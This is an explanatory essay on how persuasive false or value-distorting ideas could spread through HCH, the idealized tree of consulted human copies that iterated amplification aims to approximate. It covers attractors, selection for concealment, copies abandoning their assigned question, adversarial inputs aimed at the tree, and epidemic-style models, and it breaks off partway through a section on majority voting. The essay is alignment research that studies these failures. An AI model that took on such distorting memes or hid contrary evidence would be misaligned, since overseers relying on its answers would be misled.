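# How false or distorting ideas could spread through a tree of consulted human copies (HCH)

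## What a tree of consulted copies is, and what spreading would mean in it

HCH is an idealized procedure in which a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, each of which can consult further copies. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the acronym, like the procedure, contains itself. HCH can't be built exactly as described because it requires perfect copies of a human being. Some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want) use it to describe what a well-trained system should aim for.

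A long-standing worry about HCH is that a copy somewhere in the tree could come up with an idea that is very persuasive but false, or that warps the values of whoever reads it. Each copy above could then believe the idea and repeat it until it becomes the final answer, much as an ideology or a financial mania can spread through a population.

### The definition

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018; first published in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer any question if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano offered this as the best way then known to precisely define "a human's enlightened judgment", and acknowledged that it had many problems.

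The definition leaves open where the consulting stops. If Hugh hands every question to the machine unchanged, nobody ever does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, gave the usual solution, which is that Hugh answers what he can and splits anything too complicated into smaller questions for the machine. The result is a tree. The root is the copy who gets the original question and gives the final answer, and the leaves are the copies who answer without consulting anyone.

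HCH matters in practice because of a training method called iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed that a person answer questions with help from several copies of an AI model, that the model then learn to produce those answers alone, and that the cycle repeat with the improved model. If all goes well, they wrote, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) wrote that the version of the method that relies on imitation arrives at HCH if data, model size and training time are unlimited. Better training therefore brings the model closer to HCH, including any flaws HCH has. Hubinger hoped that the people in the tree would supply all of its "optimization power" and that none would come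 from "memetic selection", the process by which catchier ideas outlast less catchy ones whatever their merit.

The 2018 experiments cannot show whether that hope is sound, because Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a hand-coded algorithm, which could not be misled by an argument. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

Systems structured like HCH now exist, with language models in place of people. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) is about training AI agents that delegate subtasks to new instances of themselves, which can delegate again. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can also create subagents, and one script can launch thousands of them in parallel. These are the closest systems to HCH that have been built. How much we can learn from them about copies of a person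 is a separate question.

### Who can tell what to whom

Each copy receives one message from the parent above it, a question at the start, and sends back one answer at the end. Siblings, meaning copies who work for the same parent, never communicate with each other. Vaniver pointed out a drawback of this: copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times, because they don't know what copies in other branches have done.

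The silence between siblings looks like a strong barrier to contagion, and it is one, but it has a gap. In the procedure that Christiano and colleagues set out, the person asks subquestions one at a time. The record of one copy's work runs

(Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A),

where Q is the question received, each Qᵢ is a subquestion, each Aᵢ is the answer to it, and A is the copy's own answer. The copy writes Q₂ after reading A₁. An idea that arrives in A₁ can therefore color the wording of every later subquestion and travel down into branches that had no contact with its source. The parent is the carrier.

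Siblings can also make the same mistake without communicating, because they start with the same memories and character. If a thousand of them receive the same question, with nothing random to tell them apart, they will all return the same answer, including any mistakes in it.

The version described so far is now called weak HCH. Christiano later proposed a stronger version, which Ought, a research organization that studied how to split up thinking tasks, explains in detail in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Strong HCH allows follow-up messages. A copy who writes to a helper, labeled @1, gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for the helper as it is after the exchange. The copy can then continue the conversation with @2 or go back to @1, who remembers none of it. The scheme also has pointers, which are labels for a piece of data or for a helper in a particular state.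 A copy can open a pointer to data and read the contents, or pass it along unopened.

Each of these additions gives bad arguments a way to spread that weak HCH lacks. In weak HCH, a bad argument has to persuade its reader in a single text, and the helper who wrote it can't respond to objections. With follow-up messages, a helper who sincerely believes the argument can answer objections as they come up. Pointers let a copy forward a document without reading it, so the argument can bypass a copy who might have rejected it and reach copies higher in the tree in its original wording. Messages can also include pointers to helpers, so a parent can put a copy in one branch in touch with a convinced copy from another, whereas siblings in weak HCH can't communicate.

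One compensating feature of strong HCH is that the earlier state @1 survives, so a suspicious parent can always question the helper as it was before the conversation became strange. No copy can alter existing data in place. Ought favored this design partly because it is unclear what each copy should be doing when changes can reach distant parts of the tree without passing through a parent. A shared notebook that any copy could write in would remove that protection.

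### A billion copies, ten answers

In the comments on Christiano's post, a reader called cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a tree could solve with ten levels, ten queries per copy and one day of thinking for each copy. Christiano's rough guess was that such a tree, starting with people who know no calculus, could work out general relativity if the copies can use pointers. He added that most people are less optimistic. The reader was doubtful because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. No one has tested the guess.

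The size of the tree is easier to settle. It holds

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

copies, who between them put in about three million years of work. The root experiences one day of it, because the idealization stops a copy's clock while its helpers think. Nine copies in ten are leaves. The root reads ten answers, and each of those rests on the labor of some 111 million copies whom the root never hears from directly. Anything a leaf writes has to get past nine readers in a row, the last of them the root, before it can affect the final answer.

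### One message on its way up

Suppose the root's question is how a country should cut deaths from tuberculosis over the next twenty years. Seven levels down, a copy is working out whether to screen everyone who enters prison. It asks a helper how many cases the screening would find in a year. The helper asks a leaf what share of people with active tuberculosis have no cough.

A good reply from the leaf would give a percentage, a range, and a note on how reliable the surveys are. Instead, the leaf writes a stirring page in which it argues that comfortable officials count cases to avoid looking at the poverty that makes people ill. It adds that each new estimate deepens the evasion, and that anyone who sees this has a duty to tell whoever asked. The leaf believes all of this, and the page is harder to dismiss because it is partly true, since poverty does drive tuberculosis.

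The copy who is counting cases now has nine useful answers and this one. It would be sensible to guess the missing percentage and move on, and then the argument would go no further. But this copy is the same person as the writer, with the same uneasy conscience about comfortable officials, so they send up a vague range of cases, followed by a tight paragraph on why case counts may be the wrong thing to look at. The argument is now shorter and clearer and has a second person's endorsement, and no one further up can tell that it began as a reply to a question about coughs.

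The copy weighing prison screening reads that paragraph among ten answers. It replies that the evidence on cost is mixed, and that the deeper problem is a way of thinking about disease that the country ought to give up. Of the 111 copies in this branch, one started the second claim, two repeated it, and the other 108 had nothing to do with it. But to the copy one level higher, it looks like the considered finding of the whole branch. Seven copies have yet to read the claim.

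Copies should not drop every answer that strays from the question. Ought describes each copy's job as returning whatever is most helpful to the one who created it, and sometimes that means saying the question is misconceived. If the surveys behind the cough figure were fraudulent, the root would want to know. Copies that filtered out every surprising message from below would lose the corrections the tree most needs.

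### Memes and attractors

A meme is anything one copy can pick up from another's text and pass on, such as an idea, an argument, a framing or a tone. It may be true or false. The leaf's argument is a meme, and so would be a sound point about fraudulent surveys.

An attractor is a small set of messages where a copy who receives one tends to produce another from the same set. The wording can change at every step, as it did in the tuberculosis case, as long as each new message belongs to the set. Attractors can be benign. For example, a carefully hedged answer may well lead its reader to hedge carefully too. An ordinary mistake usually isn't an attractor. If a leaf misplaces a decimal point, the error may carry into numbers calculated further up the tree, but reading the wrong number doesn't make other copies more likely to misplace decimal points.

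Christiano described the extreme case before HCH had its name. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, J is a function that answers questions, and R[J] is the function that results when a person answers each question while consulting J. When J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, and J counts as the person's considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J may give random answers, but there may be several, and some may be awful. For example, a "virus" V could be an answer that leads anyone who reads it to answer their own question with V. A function that answers every question with V would then satisfy J = R[J]. Christiano thought this unlikely, because a person can answer some questions directly and would probably not answer those with V, but added that harmful effects could still spread through related questions without perfect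 copying.

When cousin_it raised much the same possibility about HCH, Christiano agreed that the definition allows more than one solution if questions can lead back to themselves, and that someone has to rule out the bad ones. In a finite tree, the leaves consult no one, so copies cannot just pass V around in a circle, and some copy has to write it first.

### Three ways for the answer to go wrong

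The root might come to believe something false, such as that screening prisoners finds almost no one. An outsider with good data could in principle catch the error.

The root might also get every number right but come to care about different things. After reading enough eloquent arguments against counting, it may no longer treat fewer deaths as the goal. This could happen wherever answers to subquestions are combined, because, as Christiano and colleagues noted, combining them usually involves value judgments as well as facts. A change in values is also much harder to call an error, since HCH was meant to show what a person would think after a great deal of reflection, and reflection sometimes ought to change a person's values. Christiano suggested using HCH itself to judge whether practical approximations to it stay true to the person's enlightened judgment, but that check is worthless if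 the idea already determines HCH's answers. To call the change a distortion, one has to ask whether the person at the start would have accepted the way it came about.

The third possibility is that the answer gets worse without any idea spreading. If the copy who counts cases throws the leaf's page away, the root still ends up with a slightly poorer estimate, because the cough figure is missing. Splitting a task can do this even when no one writes anything persuasive. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a study in which delegating subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks identified what a conversation was about but lost the question of whether the AI assistant in it was behaving suspiciously. So evidence that divided work gives bad answers doesn't by itself show that ideas are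 spreading.

### What decides whether it reaches the root

The seeding rate is the fraction of copies that would write something like the leaf's page unprompted. At a rate of one in a million, the ten-level tree would contain about 1,100 such pages, so rarity alone doesn't keep the idea out. Its spread then depends on uptake, the chance that a copy who reads the idea in one answer passes it on in its own.

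This leaves two questions. The first is whether the copies share their weaknesses. An argument that persuades one person will often fail to persuade a stranger, but here the next reader is the same person, though with a different question and nine other answers to weigh. The second is whether the tree dampens or amplifies an idea. Each copy reduces ten answers to one, which gives a bad idea many chances to be dropped, but any of those ten answers could also introduce one.

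## The arguments that a bad idea would spread, and the replies

No one has observed a bad idea spreading through HCH, so the arguments that one would spread rest on reasoning about how a person would treat messages from copies of themselves. Some of these arguments depend on very odd conditions, while others require only a large tree and ordinary human habits.

### An answer that causes itself

In the oddest version of the argument, no one originates the bad answer. In a comment under Christiano's post, cousin_it imagined HCH returning a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. This is close to Christiano's own virus V. cousin_it also described a case without brainwashing, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and that no one can communicate the proof. Each copy hears from a trusted source that the claim is true and that the reasons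 can't be put into words, and then reports the same thing.

A scene in a Harry Potter fan novel shows how such an answer could come from nowhere. Harry can send a sheet of paper back in time, and he wants the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to multiply the two numbers on the sheet he receives from his future self, then send back the same pair if the product is right or the next pair on his list if it is wrong. If he follows this plan, the only consistent loop seems to be the one in which the sheet has the right factors, 397 and 457. Instead, he receives a sheet with "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME" written on it in shaky handwriting, which frightens him so much that he copies the message in equally shaky handwriting and sends it back. This loop is also consistent, because he abandoned the plan.

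The trick needs a loop, and a finite tree has none, so somebody would have to write the universal answer before anyone could repeat it. Where loops are possible, Christiano didn't trust any method to arrive at the good solution on its own. Vaniver suggested keeping loops out by having each copy pass down the whole history of questions above it, so that a copy who gets an ancestor's question back would notice.

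Loops are harder to avoid in training. When a model learns to imitate a person who consults that same model, its target changes whenever the model does, and cousin_it asked whether such an approximation would settle on the right solution. Rafael Harth, another commenter on Christiano's post, described building one in rounds, by training a predictor of the unaided person, then a predictor of the person with access to the first predictor, and so on. Each round adds one level to a tree that has a bottom, so here too someone would have to come up with a universal answer.

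The answers may still never settle. Suppose messages have a maximum length and the person always reacts to the same messages in the same way. A finite table could then list the reply to every possible message, and each round would turn one table into another. There are only finitely many tables, so the sequence must eventually repeat. It might settle on one table or cycle through several forever, and it could take an extremely long time to do either.

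Training could also reward a model for making people predictable. If the model's score depends on how well it predicts what a person will write after reading its answers, it scores better with answers that make people easy to predict, such as a page that reliably makes its reader write something sad.

### Going down and coming back up

Most of the worry about HCH depends only on attractors, small sets of messages that tend to produce more of the same, and not on a perfect loop. Questions passed down the tree and answers passed up it differ in this respect.

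Consider just the first question that each copy asks. No answers have come back yet when the copy writes it, so it depends on nothing except the question the copy received. The chain of first questions down one edge of the tree is therefore a single function applied over and over:

q, f(q), f(f(q)), …

where f(q) is the first thing the person asks when given q. It is easy to see how such a chain could get stuck. Someone with a question about malaria vaccines might begin by asking about malaria drugs, and someone with a question about malaria drugs might begin by asking about vaccines. That chain would never end. HCH is useful only if it does end, so the person has to work by rules that bring every chain to the point where a copy asks nothing. Asking nothing is an attractor as well, and a harmless one.

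A chain of questions can end on schedule and still affect the copies along it in odd ways. Suppose a very sad question leads whoever reads it to write a sad first question of their own. Every copy along that chain of first questions then works in a sad mood that the original problem didn't justify, until a leaf answers without asking anything.

Answers are harder to trap, because a copy writing an answer has a question to deal with and perhaps ten replies to combine. There is almost certainly no small set of messages such that a reply from the set to the first subquestion guarantees an answer from the set, whatever the question. A copy adding up a column of figures, for example, is unlikely to be swayed by a rant about comfortable officials. Answers therefore need a looser definition. A *probable attractor* is a set of messages that a copy's answer will probably stay in if one of the replies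 is in it, given the usual questions and other replies. How long the pattern lasts depends on how often copies break it. If one copy in ten does, it lasts about ten levels on average. If copies become less likely to break it the longer it has lasted, it might never end.

Intuitions conflict about how common probable attractors are. A process with an attractor will mostly stay in it when a little random noise is added, which suggests that probable attractors are very common. But if an opponent chooses the noise, one well-aimed nudge may be enough to escape, which suggests that they are rare. Their size also matters. If people had billions of tiny attractors, learning that a tree had fallen into one would tell us almost nothing. If they have a few large ones, and messages fall into them within three or four levels, then messages at most levels of a ten-level tree would be in an attractor, and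 the tree's answers to quite different questions would start to look alike.

### Why the lasting ones look ordinary

An exotic message, such as a pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes viewers into passing it on, would make a very poor attractor. The pattern works only if every detail is right, and each copy would have to reproduce it while working on an unrelated task. After a single mistake, the next reader would see some flickering lights and carry on as normal.

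A pattern lasts only if copies who receive a slightly garbled version tend, through normal habits of mind, to write a less garbled one. Indignation works like this. A reader who gets a muddled complaint about comfortable officials, and who shares the feeling, will supply the missing force and a better example. In the tuberculosis case, the second copy did this by condensing a page into a tight paragraph. The big, durable attractors will therefore probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human tendencies.

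People often compare bad ideas in HCH to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has tuned to make a system fail, such as a photograph altered slightly so that an image classifier names the wrong animal. Adversarial examples are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless somebody is looking for them. Attractors are easier to eliminate, since a change in the person's instructions might remove one. But ordinary human tendencies can lead people to them, so a tree could fall into one even if nobody was trying to make it fail.

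A rival with a powerful AI system might also attack HCH deliberately, by searching for a document that looks innocuous to the root but leads some copy deeper in the tree to ask a damaging question. Telling the copies to avoid strange searches of their own wouldn't help, because the rival's search would take place outside HCH. One reply is that HCH would do its work before any such rival could reach it. That is a hope about timing, and it doesn't address what would happen if the document arrived.

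Four kinds of attractor seem plausible for a person in HCH, though this is guesswork about people:

- A framing. If a question treats prison screening as a matter of cost per case, the subquestions will be about cost, the answers will come back in dollars, and prisoners' rights may never come up. Had the question begun with rights, the same person would have gone on just as happily about rights.
- A message that works through normal reasoning. It might be a convincing argument that everyone should be doing something else, or an apparent solution to the entire problem, which any conscientious helper would want to send up.
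- A style or a mood. Sad text that makes its reader write sad text is the simplest case, a sort of game of telephone with emotions.
- A message so appealing that the person breaks a sensible resolution. A joke might be so funny that a copy sends it up along with the population figures. A seductive conspiracy theory could get through the same way.

Conspiracy theories are bad almost by definition, but framings, arguments and moods can be good, and a tree that couldn't pass on a good framing would work less well. The worry is that the copies end up thinking in unusual ways that have little to do with the question, and that no single large attractor of good reasoning is likely to pull them back. Bad answers may be more alike than good ones. A good answer about tuberculosis looks nothing like a good answer about prime numbers, while a lament about the state of the world could turn up in response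 to either question.

### When persuasiveness and truth come apart

The reason to expect lasting attractors to be bad on average resembles a problem that AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. Goodhart's law is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the extremal version, two things that go together in ordinary cases may no longer do so in extreme ones. For example, students who ask more questions may learn more, but a student who asks a question every ten seconds would learn almost nothing.

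Among ordinary messages in books and conversation, what a thoughtful person finds worth repeating matches what is true and useful fairly closely. But the messages that remain after many rounds of passing on are the ones this particular person finds unusually easy to repeat. Some will have lasted because they are right and others because they suit the person's psychology, including its weak spots, and the next reader can't tell which from how long a message has survived.

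Nine handoffs may be too few to reach such extremes, especially when each copy also reads nine other answers full of facts about tuberculosis. The argument is stronger for questions where few facts constrain the answer. Suppose the root wants to know whether their own moral outlook is mistaken. Every copy starts the day with that outlook, asks questions that make sense from inside it, and interprets the replies accordingly. The root could have the copies search widely for arguments that might change their mind, but the arguments that reach the root will be the ones that copies of this person are most likely to pass on. People rarely make much philosophical progress in a single day, and HCH's answers to such questions may depend heavily on the frame of mind the person happened to start with.

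### Selection without any villains

A bad idea can climb a single line of copies. The selection argument is about what happens when there are a great many lines.

Somewhere far down the tree, a copy ignores its assigned task and writes that the person who asked the original question urgently needs to know something, and attaches an argument. The copy above has to decide whether to pass this on. Copies pass on some arguments more often than others, for reasons that may have nothing to do with whether the arguments are correct, and the ones they find most compelling go furthest. Even if such messages are rare, a big enough tree will contain many of them, and copies who receive several but have room for only one must choose. The message that reaches the root may have been selected from a huge number, so it could be far more compelling than a typical bad argument, much as the tallest of a million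 people is far taller than the average person.

The tree could favor concealment even if every copy means well and thinks they are being honest. Suppose people have a mild reflex to leave out evidence against their own answers. A copy who leaves out a bit more will tend to sound more convincing, so their answer will spread further. The parents see tidy, confident answers and can't tell what is missing. Hubinger hoped that this kind of memetic selection would contribute nothing.

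A rule that copies must stick to the question may not stop a bad idea from spreading, because copies with decent values would sometimes break it. Suppose a copy is asked for the capital of France but knows that answering "42" will save the world and that any other answer will doom it. A copy with decent values would answer "42". Anyone who wants a tree of such copies has to accept that they will abandon the question when they believe something else matters far more, and a persuasive bad idea can make them believe that.

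The comparison with evolution is limited because evolution needs reproduction as well as competition, and in weak HCH an answer has exactly one reader. A message can be passed up or dropped, but it can't multiply. Competition between messages also tends to come late. With ten branches at every level, two randomly chosen leaves have a nine in ten chance of sharing no ancestor below the root, so most pairs of rival messages would each have to get past eight readers before anyone compared them.

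Messages can multiply only on the way down the tree, when a parent includes an idea from one answer in the remaining questions. This also means that a message can persuade a parent gradually. A short answer is unlikely to convert anyone to a new worldview by itself, but it may only need to make the parent curious enough to ask another question, whose answer then raises a further one.

### The same blind spots at every level

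An argument would be unlikely to get past nine strangers, but it has a better chance of getting past nine readers in HCH, because they are all the same person.

The copy who wrote the bad paragraph believed it for a reason. Perhaps they once read a vivid book about callous officials, or are easily swayed by arguments that make them feel guilty, or never quite understood sampling error. The copy who reads the paragraph shares that history, weakness or misunderstanding. If the argument depends on a mistake the writer couldn't see, the reader probably can't see it either, even though catching such mistakes is what would make a second reader useful. The paragraph also sounds natural to the reader and uses examples they might have picked themselves. And the reader has good reason to trust the writer, whom they know to be honest and well-meaning.

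More copies are a good defense against random failures. Suppose that on one day in a million, this person wakes up with an overwhelming wish to wreck everything. If ten copies work together, the chance that two or more of them have such a day at once is about one in 22 billion, and the others can outvote a single saboteur. But adding copies doesn't help against a clever argument for sabotage that works on this person, because it would persuade all ten if they saw it. Taking a vote would make matters worse, because the verdict would be unanimous.

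A crowd has some protection against this, because an idea that some people find irresistible won't appeal to others, and those people won't pass it on. If a rumor has to get through nine people in a row, and each independently has a fifty-fifty chance of resisting it, it gets through about once in 500 tries. If the nine are copies of one person, and there is a fifty-fifty chance that this person is the type to fall for it, the rumor could get through about half the time.

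HCH is a psychological monoculture because everyone in it is a copy of the same person. This should make attractors larger, meaning that more messages fall into them, and longer-lasting. They might also get stranger, since no one with different tastes is there to notice that they are odd.

The problem could take a less familiar form in AI systems. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What if memes are common in highly capable minds?*, compared memes to sailors and people to ships. To predict where a ship will go next, knowing whether merchants or pirates are aboard helps more than knowing the size of the hold. In a comment on the post, Daniel Filan pointed out that memes need a population to spread in, and that a large number of AI systems that work in much the same way might form one. If those systems think differently from people, their memes would differ too, and might be harder to predict. Kokotajlo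 worried that a few early systems would carry normal human ideas and seem perfectly well-behaved, and that different ideas would flourish only once there were many systems.

Donald Hobson objected that we can't conclude anything about AI systems from the fact that people are full of memes, and Kokotajlo replied that he was only raising the possibility. The objection matters for models trained to approximate HCH, which might be more or less suggestible than the person they imitate, but it doesn't apply to HCH itself, where the copies are people.

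Even perfect copies may not all accept the same bad argument, because they encounter it in different circumstances. The copy that wrote the argument may have spent all day on it, while the copy reading it sees it for the first time, with a different question to answer and other replies to consider. People often find faults in emails they wrote the night before. In the same way, a copy may well catch what another missed through fatigue or enthusiasm. But only a different person or evidence from outside the tree could help catch a mistake that this person would miss in any mood.

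### "Just a bunch of humans"

Defenders of HCH reply that it is just a group of humans. We know roughly what people are like and can reason about how they would work together, which is harder to do for a neural network that learned to produce whatever output wins approval. We can also tell the people not to do anything foolish, such as working through an arbitrary computer program by hand and trusting the result.

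Human society, like HCH, consists only of humans, yet it regularly does things that no sensible member would have chosen. Even cautious steps can add up to a bad result. Suppose a copy asks what the user wants, gets back a description of the user's values, and then asks what behavior would serve those values best. Each question is harmless by itself, but together they set up a search for the most effective way to get something, and no copy has told anyone to stop if the user objects.

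This reply also depends heavily on the careful instructions. Telling every copy to answer only simple arithmetic questions would make HCH safe but useless, so a claim that HCH is safe means little unless HCH also has some level of ability. Defenders can accept this and say that careful instructions are more likely to leave HCH too weak than dangerous. They may well be right, but that defense no longer relies on the copies being human, and a weak HCH is a poor guide to anyone's enlightened judgment.

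### Copies with nothing to gain

A better reply is that HCH lacks some of the problems that make human organizations go wrong. People in companies want different things, so they take credit for each other's work, protect their budgets and tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. They are also expensive, so there are never enough of them to coordinate everything. In economic models of the firm, removing conflicts of interest removes most of the inefficiency. Copies of one person share the same values, and in the idealization their labor is free, so there is less reason to expect them to fail in the way that companies do.

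Part of the answer is that people who agree with each other still lack information. Early in the Covid pandemic, the residents of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating over who could do what. They then replaced most of the negotiating with a tax. Each resident calculated how much infection risk they had taken on, in millionths of a case, and paid the house a dollar per millionth. The residents had already trusted each other to be honest, but they had lacked an easy way to know how much risk one person's outing imposed on everyone else. A parent in HCH who receives ten answers has a similar problem. The parent knows that all ten writers meant well, but still has to work out which of them to believe.

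The supporting evidence from real organizations is weaker. People who have worked at startups of about twenty employees report plenty of coordination problems, even though nearly everyone was trying to help. But those employees were different people with different careers, and copies of one person would be much more alike.

The point about information is much weaker because labor in HCH is free. If finding something out is merely laborious, HCH can set another ten thousand copies to work on it. Perhaps 99% of the copies could spend their time checking the rest, which no company could afford. But somebody has to design good checks, which may be about as hard as the original problem, and the only person available to design them is the one whose errors they are supposed to catch. Extra copies therefore help much more when a task is long than when the person doesn't know what to look for.

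The selection argument doesn't depend on a conflict of interest, so the copies' shared values don't refute it. But they do weaken the analogies used to illustrate it, because in most familiar manias somebody gains by spreading the idea, whether by selling shares, winning votes or attracting churchgoers. It is hard to know how strong a mania could get among copies who gain nothing by it. The main danger may instead be that a very large tree of copies, which is in effect a giant bureaucracy, does badly simply because people are bad at running bureaucracies.

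### Would our own research end up in the same place?

Another reply is that the argument also applies to the researchers who make it, since they too think, write things down, and later read what they and their colleagues wrote. If they could plausibly find a solution, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them with more time should find it too. If the imitation would end up in some strange attractor, the researchers were presumably headed there themselves.

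A critic of this argument has to name a difference between the tree and the researchers that makes the tree worse. One candidate is the bottleneck between copies, since a researcher keeps their whole mind from one day to the next, while a copy gets only a few pages of text. A researcher also doesn't have to produce an answer by the end of each day, as a copy does. And researchers disagree with each other, run experiments that fail, and spend time with families who don't share their obsessions.

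The demand for a daily answer is easy to relax. The root could ask for the most useful thoughts the person could have about a problem in N days of work. If N is more than one, the copy who gets this question asks another copy for the most useful thoughts from N − 1 days, reads them, and spends the rest of the day improving on them. If N is one, the copy thinks and writes. The result is a long chain of copies that works much like a researcher who loses their memory every night but keeps a very good diary. The researcher loses any intuitions they didn't write down, and the time spent reading the diary. If a day is too short to read and improve on the earlier work, the copies could have a month.

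This does make HCH more like ordinary research. But it also gives an attractor nearly ideal conditions to spread, because each copy now reads one document by one author and has no other answers to compare it with.

Even if the comparison holds, it shows only that HCH would do no worse than we would, which is not very reassuring. Someone convinced by the selection argument will probably think that bad but catchy ideas already do our civilization a lot of harm. The hope was that HCH would show what a person would conclude after much better reflection than anyone can manage now.

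### Would a wary person fall for it?

A reader who believes the selection argument may still expect their own copies to be an exception, because those copies would know about attractors and spend much of their effort guarding against them. They would be suspicious of any answer that urged them to tell the root something, and they would keep looking for facts to check claims against, ideally with experiments.

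Most people would probably say that an organization staffed entirely by themselves would avoid the usual stupidities. Most of them would probably be wrong, since existing organizations are staffed by people much like them. A person's feeling that their own copies would do better is therefore weak evidence, even to that person, that they would. Some wary people might also refuse to take part, and a tree full of such people would be safe from manias but would never answer any questions.

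Wariness also works better on some attractors than on others. A copy who distrusts urgent messages will stop one that opens with a claim of urgency, but may never notice a framing, because it comes in the wording of a question and doesn't look like a claim. Warnings can spread too. Suppose a lower copy adds a note to its answer, warning that a seductive idea has infected other branches and asking every copy to discount answers from those branches and alert the copy above. Whether or not the warning is true, a careful reader has good reason to take it seriously and pass it on, and so does the next careful reader.

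## Mathematical models: when a tree dampens an idea and when it amplifies it

No one knows how often a copy in HCH would write something seductive and false, or how often the next copy would repeat it, so any model has to assume these rates. Simple models can still show which quantities matter and how sharply the outcome depends on them. The most useful ones are borrowed from work on epidemics, unreliable circuits, noisy broadcasts and herd behavior. They treat an idea as something a copy either passes on or drops, which is crude because a real argument may get shorter and sharper with each retelling.

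### From one level to the next

Let e be the seeding rate, a the uptake and b the branching factor, and let q be the chance that a copy at a given level puts the bad idea in its answer. A leaf reads no answers, so for a leaf q = e. A copy one level up reads b answers. Each of them contains the idea with chance q and, if it does, wins the copy over with chance a. The copy therefore escapes all of them with chance (1 − aq)ᵇ, and

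next q = e + (1 − e)(1 − (1 − aq)ᵇ).

The first term, e, covers copies who come up with the idea themselves, and the rest covers copies who don't but pick it up from the copies they consult.

While q is small, (1 − aq)ᵇ is very close to 1 − abq, so the formula simplifies to next q ≈ e + abq. After n levels,

q ≈ e(1 + ab + (ab)² + … + (ab)ⁿ⁻¹).

If ab is below 1, this sum levels off at e/(1 − ab), however tall the tree is. If ab is above 1, q ends up growing by a factor of about ab per level, until it is too large for the approximation to hold. The threshold is therefore ab = 1. Suppose that each copy asks ten subquestions and that one copy in a million comes up with the idea unprompted:

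| Uptake (a) | ab | Chance at the root of a 10-level tree | Chance at the root of a 25-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 in a million | 25 in a million |
| 0.2 | 2 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 5 | about 0.88 | above 0.99 |

Readers with an uptake of 0.2 are not very gullible, since four in five drop the idea. Even so, the chance roughly doubles at every level and passes one-half at the twentieth.

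The ten-level tree has a billion leaves, and about 1,000 of them write the bad idea. Of the 100 million copies one level up, about 200 pick it up and another 100 think of it themselves, for a total of 300. The next levels have about 70, then 15, then 3. The number of affected copies falls at each level, but the total number of copies falls faster, by a factor of ten, so the affected share rises. In most such trees the idea disappears before it gets to the top, and in about one in a thousand it reaches the root.

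The chance stops at 0.84 because the idea sometimes has no path from deep in the tree to the root. We can trace these paths by marking each helper whose answer would win the root over if it contained the idea, then doing the same for each marked helper, and so on down. With an uptake of 0.2, each copy has two such helpers on average. But about one time in six, every marked path ends, usually after a few levels, and copies further down can't pass the idea to the root.

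Epidemic models have a similar-looking threshold, but it tracks the number affected rather than the share. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how errors spread among language-model agents that work together. The risk depends on βρ(A)/δ, where β is the agents' susceptibility, δ is their recovery rate, and ρ(A), the spectral radius of the network, reflects how strongly its connections feed back into one another. If messages only travel up a tree, nothing feeds back and ρ(A) is zero. By that measure the tree could never have an epidemic, and the number of affected copies does fall from level to level. But whoever asked the original question sees only the root's answer, so the share of copies affected at each level matters more than the number.

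### An average can hide a shared weakness

The formula gives every copy the same uptake. Whether that is fair depends on why some readers fall for the idea and others don't. Suppose an argument works only on a certain kind of person, who makes up a tenth of the population, and that such people repeat it half the time they read it. Average uptake is then 0.05. In a tree staffed by strangers, each reader independently has a one in ten chance of being susceptible, so ab is 0.5 and the argument reaches the root about twice in a million tries.

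In a tree of copies, either everyone is susceptible to the argument or no one is. There is a 90% chance that no one is, and then the argument does not spread. In the remaining 10% of cases, ab is 5 and the argument reaches the root of a ten-level tree with probability 0.88. The overall risk is therefore nearly 9%, more than 40,000 times the risk among strangers, even though average uptake and the seeding rate are the same.

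This quantifies shared susceptibility, but it assumes susceptibility is a fixed trait. If a copy falls for the argument only when tired, or only when the question is about poverty, then some copies can fall for it while others don't, and the tree behaves more like a tree of strangers.

### How strong could selection be?

The strength of the selection argument depends on how much more persuasive the most compelling message in a huge tree would be than the rest. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve across messages, the most persuasive of N random messages lies very roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, a distance that grows slowly with N. More exactly, the most persuasive of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above average, of a thousand 3.2, of a million 4.9 and of a billion 6.1.

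The most persuasive of the roughly 1,100 seeded messages in the ten-level tree would be a little over three standard deviations above the typical one. A man that far above average in height would be about six foot six, which is unusual, but most people have met someone that tall. A tree would need a million times as many seeded messages for its most persuasive one to be another three standard deviations higher.

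Picking the best of N assumes that somebody compares all the candidates. In weak HCH, messages instead have to get past one reader at a time, which can filter them more strongly. A message with an uptake of 0.4 is 2⁹, or 512, times as likely to get from a leaf to the root as one with an uptake of 0.2. If one in a hundred messages seeded at the leaves has the higher uptake and the rest have the lower, the high-uptake messages make up about five-sixths of those that reach the root.

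The model also assumes that the persuasiveness of arguments follows a bell curve. If there is a limit to how often even the best sophistry can persuade this person, extra draws soon stop turning up more persuasive arguments. But a big enough tree will probably contain an exceptionally persuasive argument if a handful exist that are far stronger than the rest. There may also be fewer independent draws than the size of the tree suggests, because copies of the same person who go wrong might keep writing much the same thing.

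### Outvoting a mistake

A parent could ask three helpers the same question and go with the majority. If each helper is wrong independently with chance q, and wrong helpers all give the same wrong answer, the majority is wrong with chance

3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3q² − 2q³.

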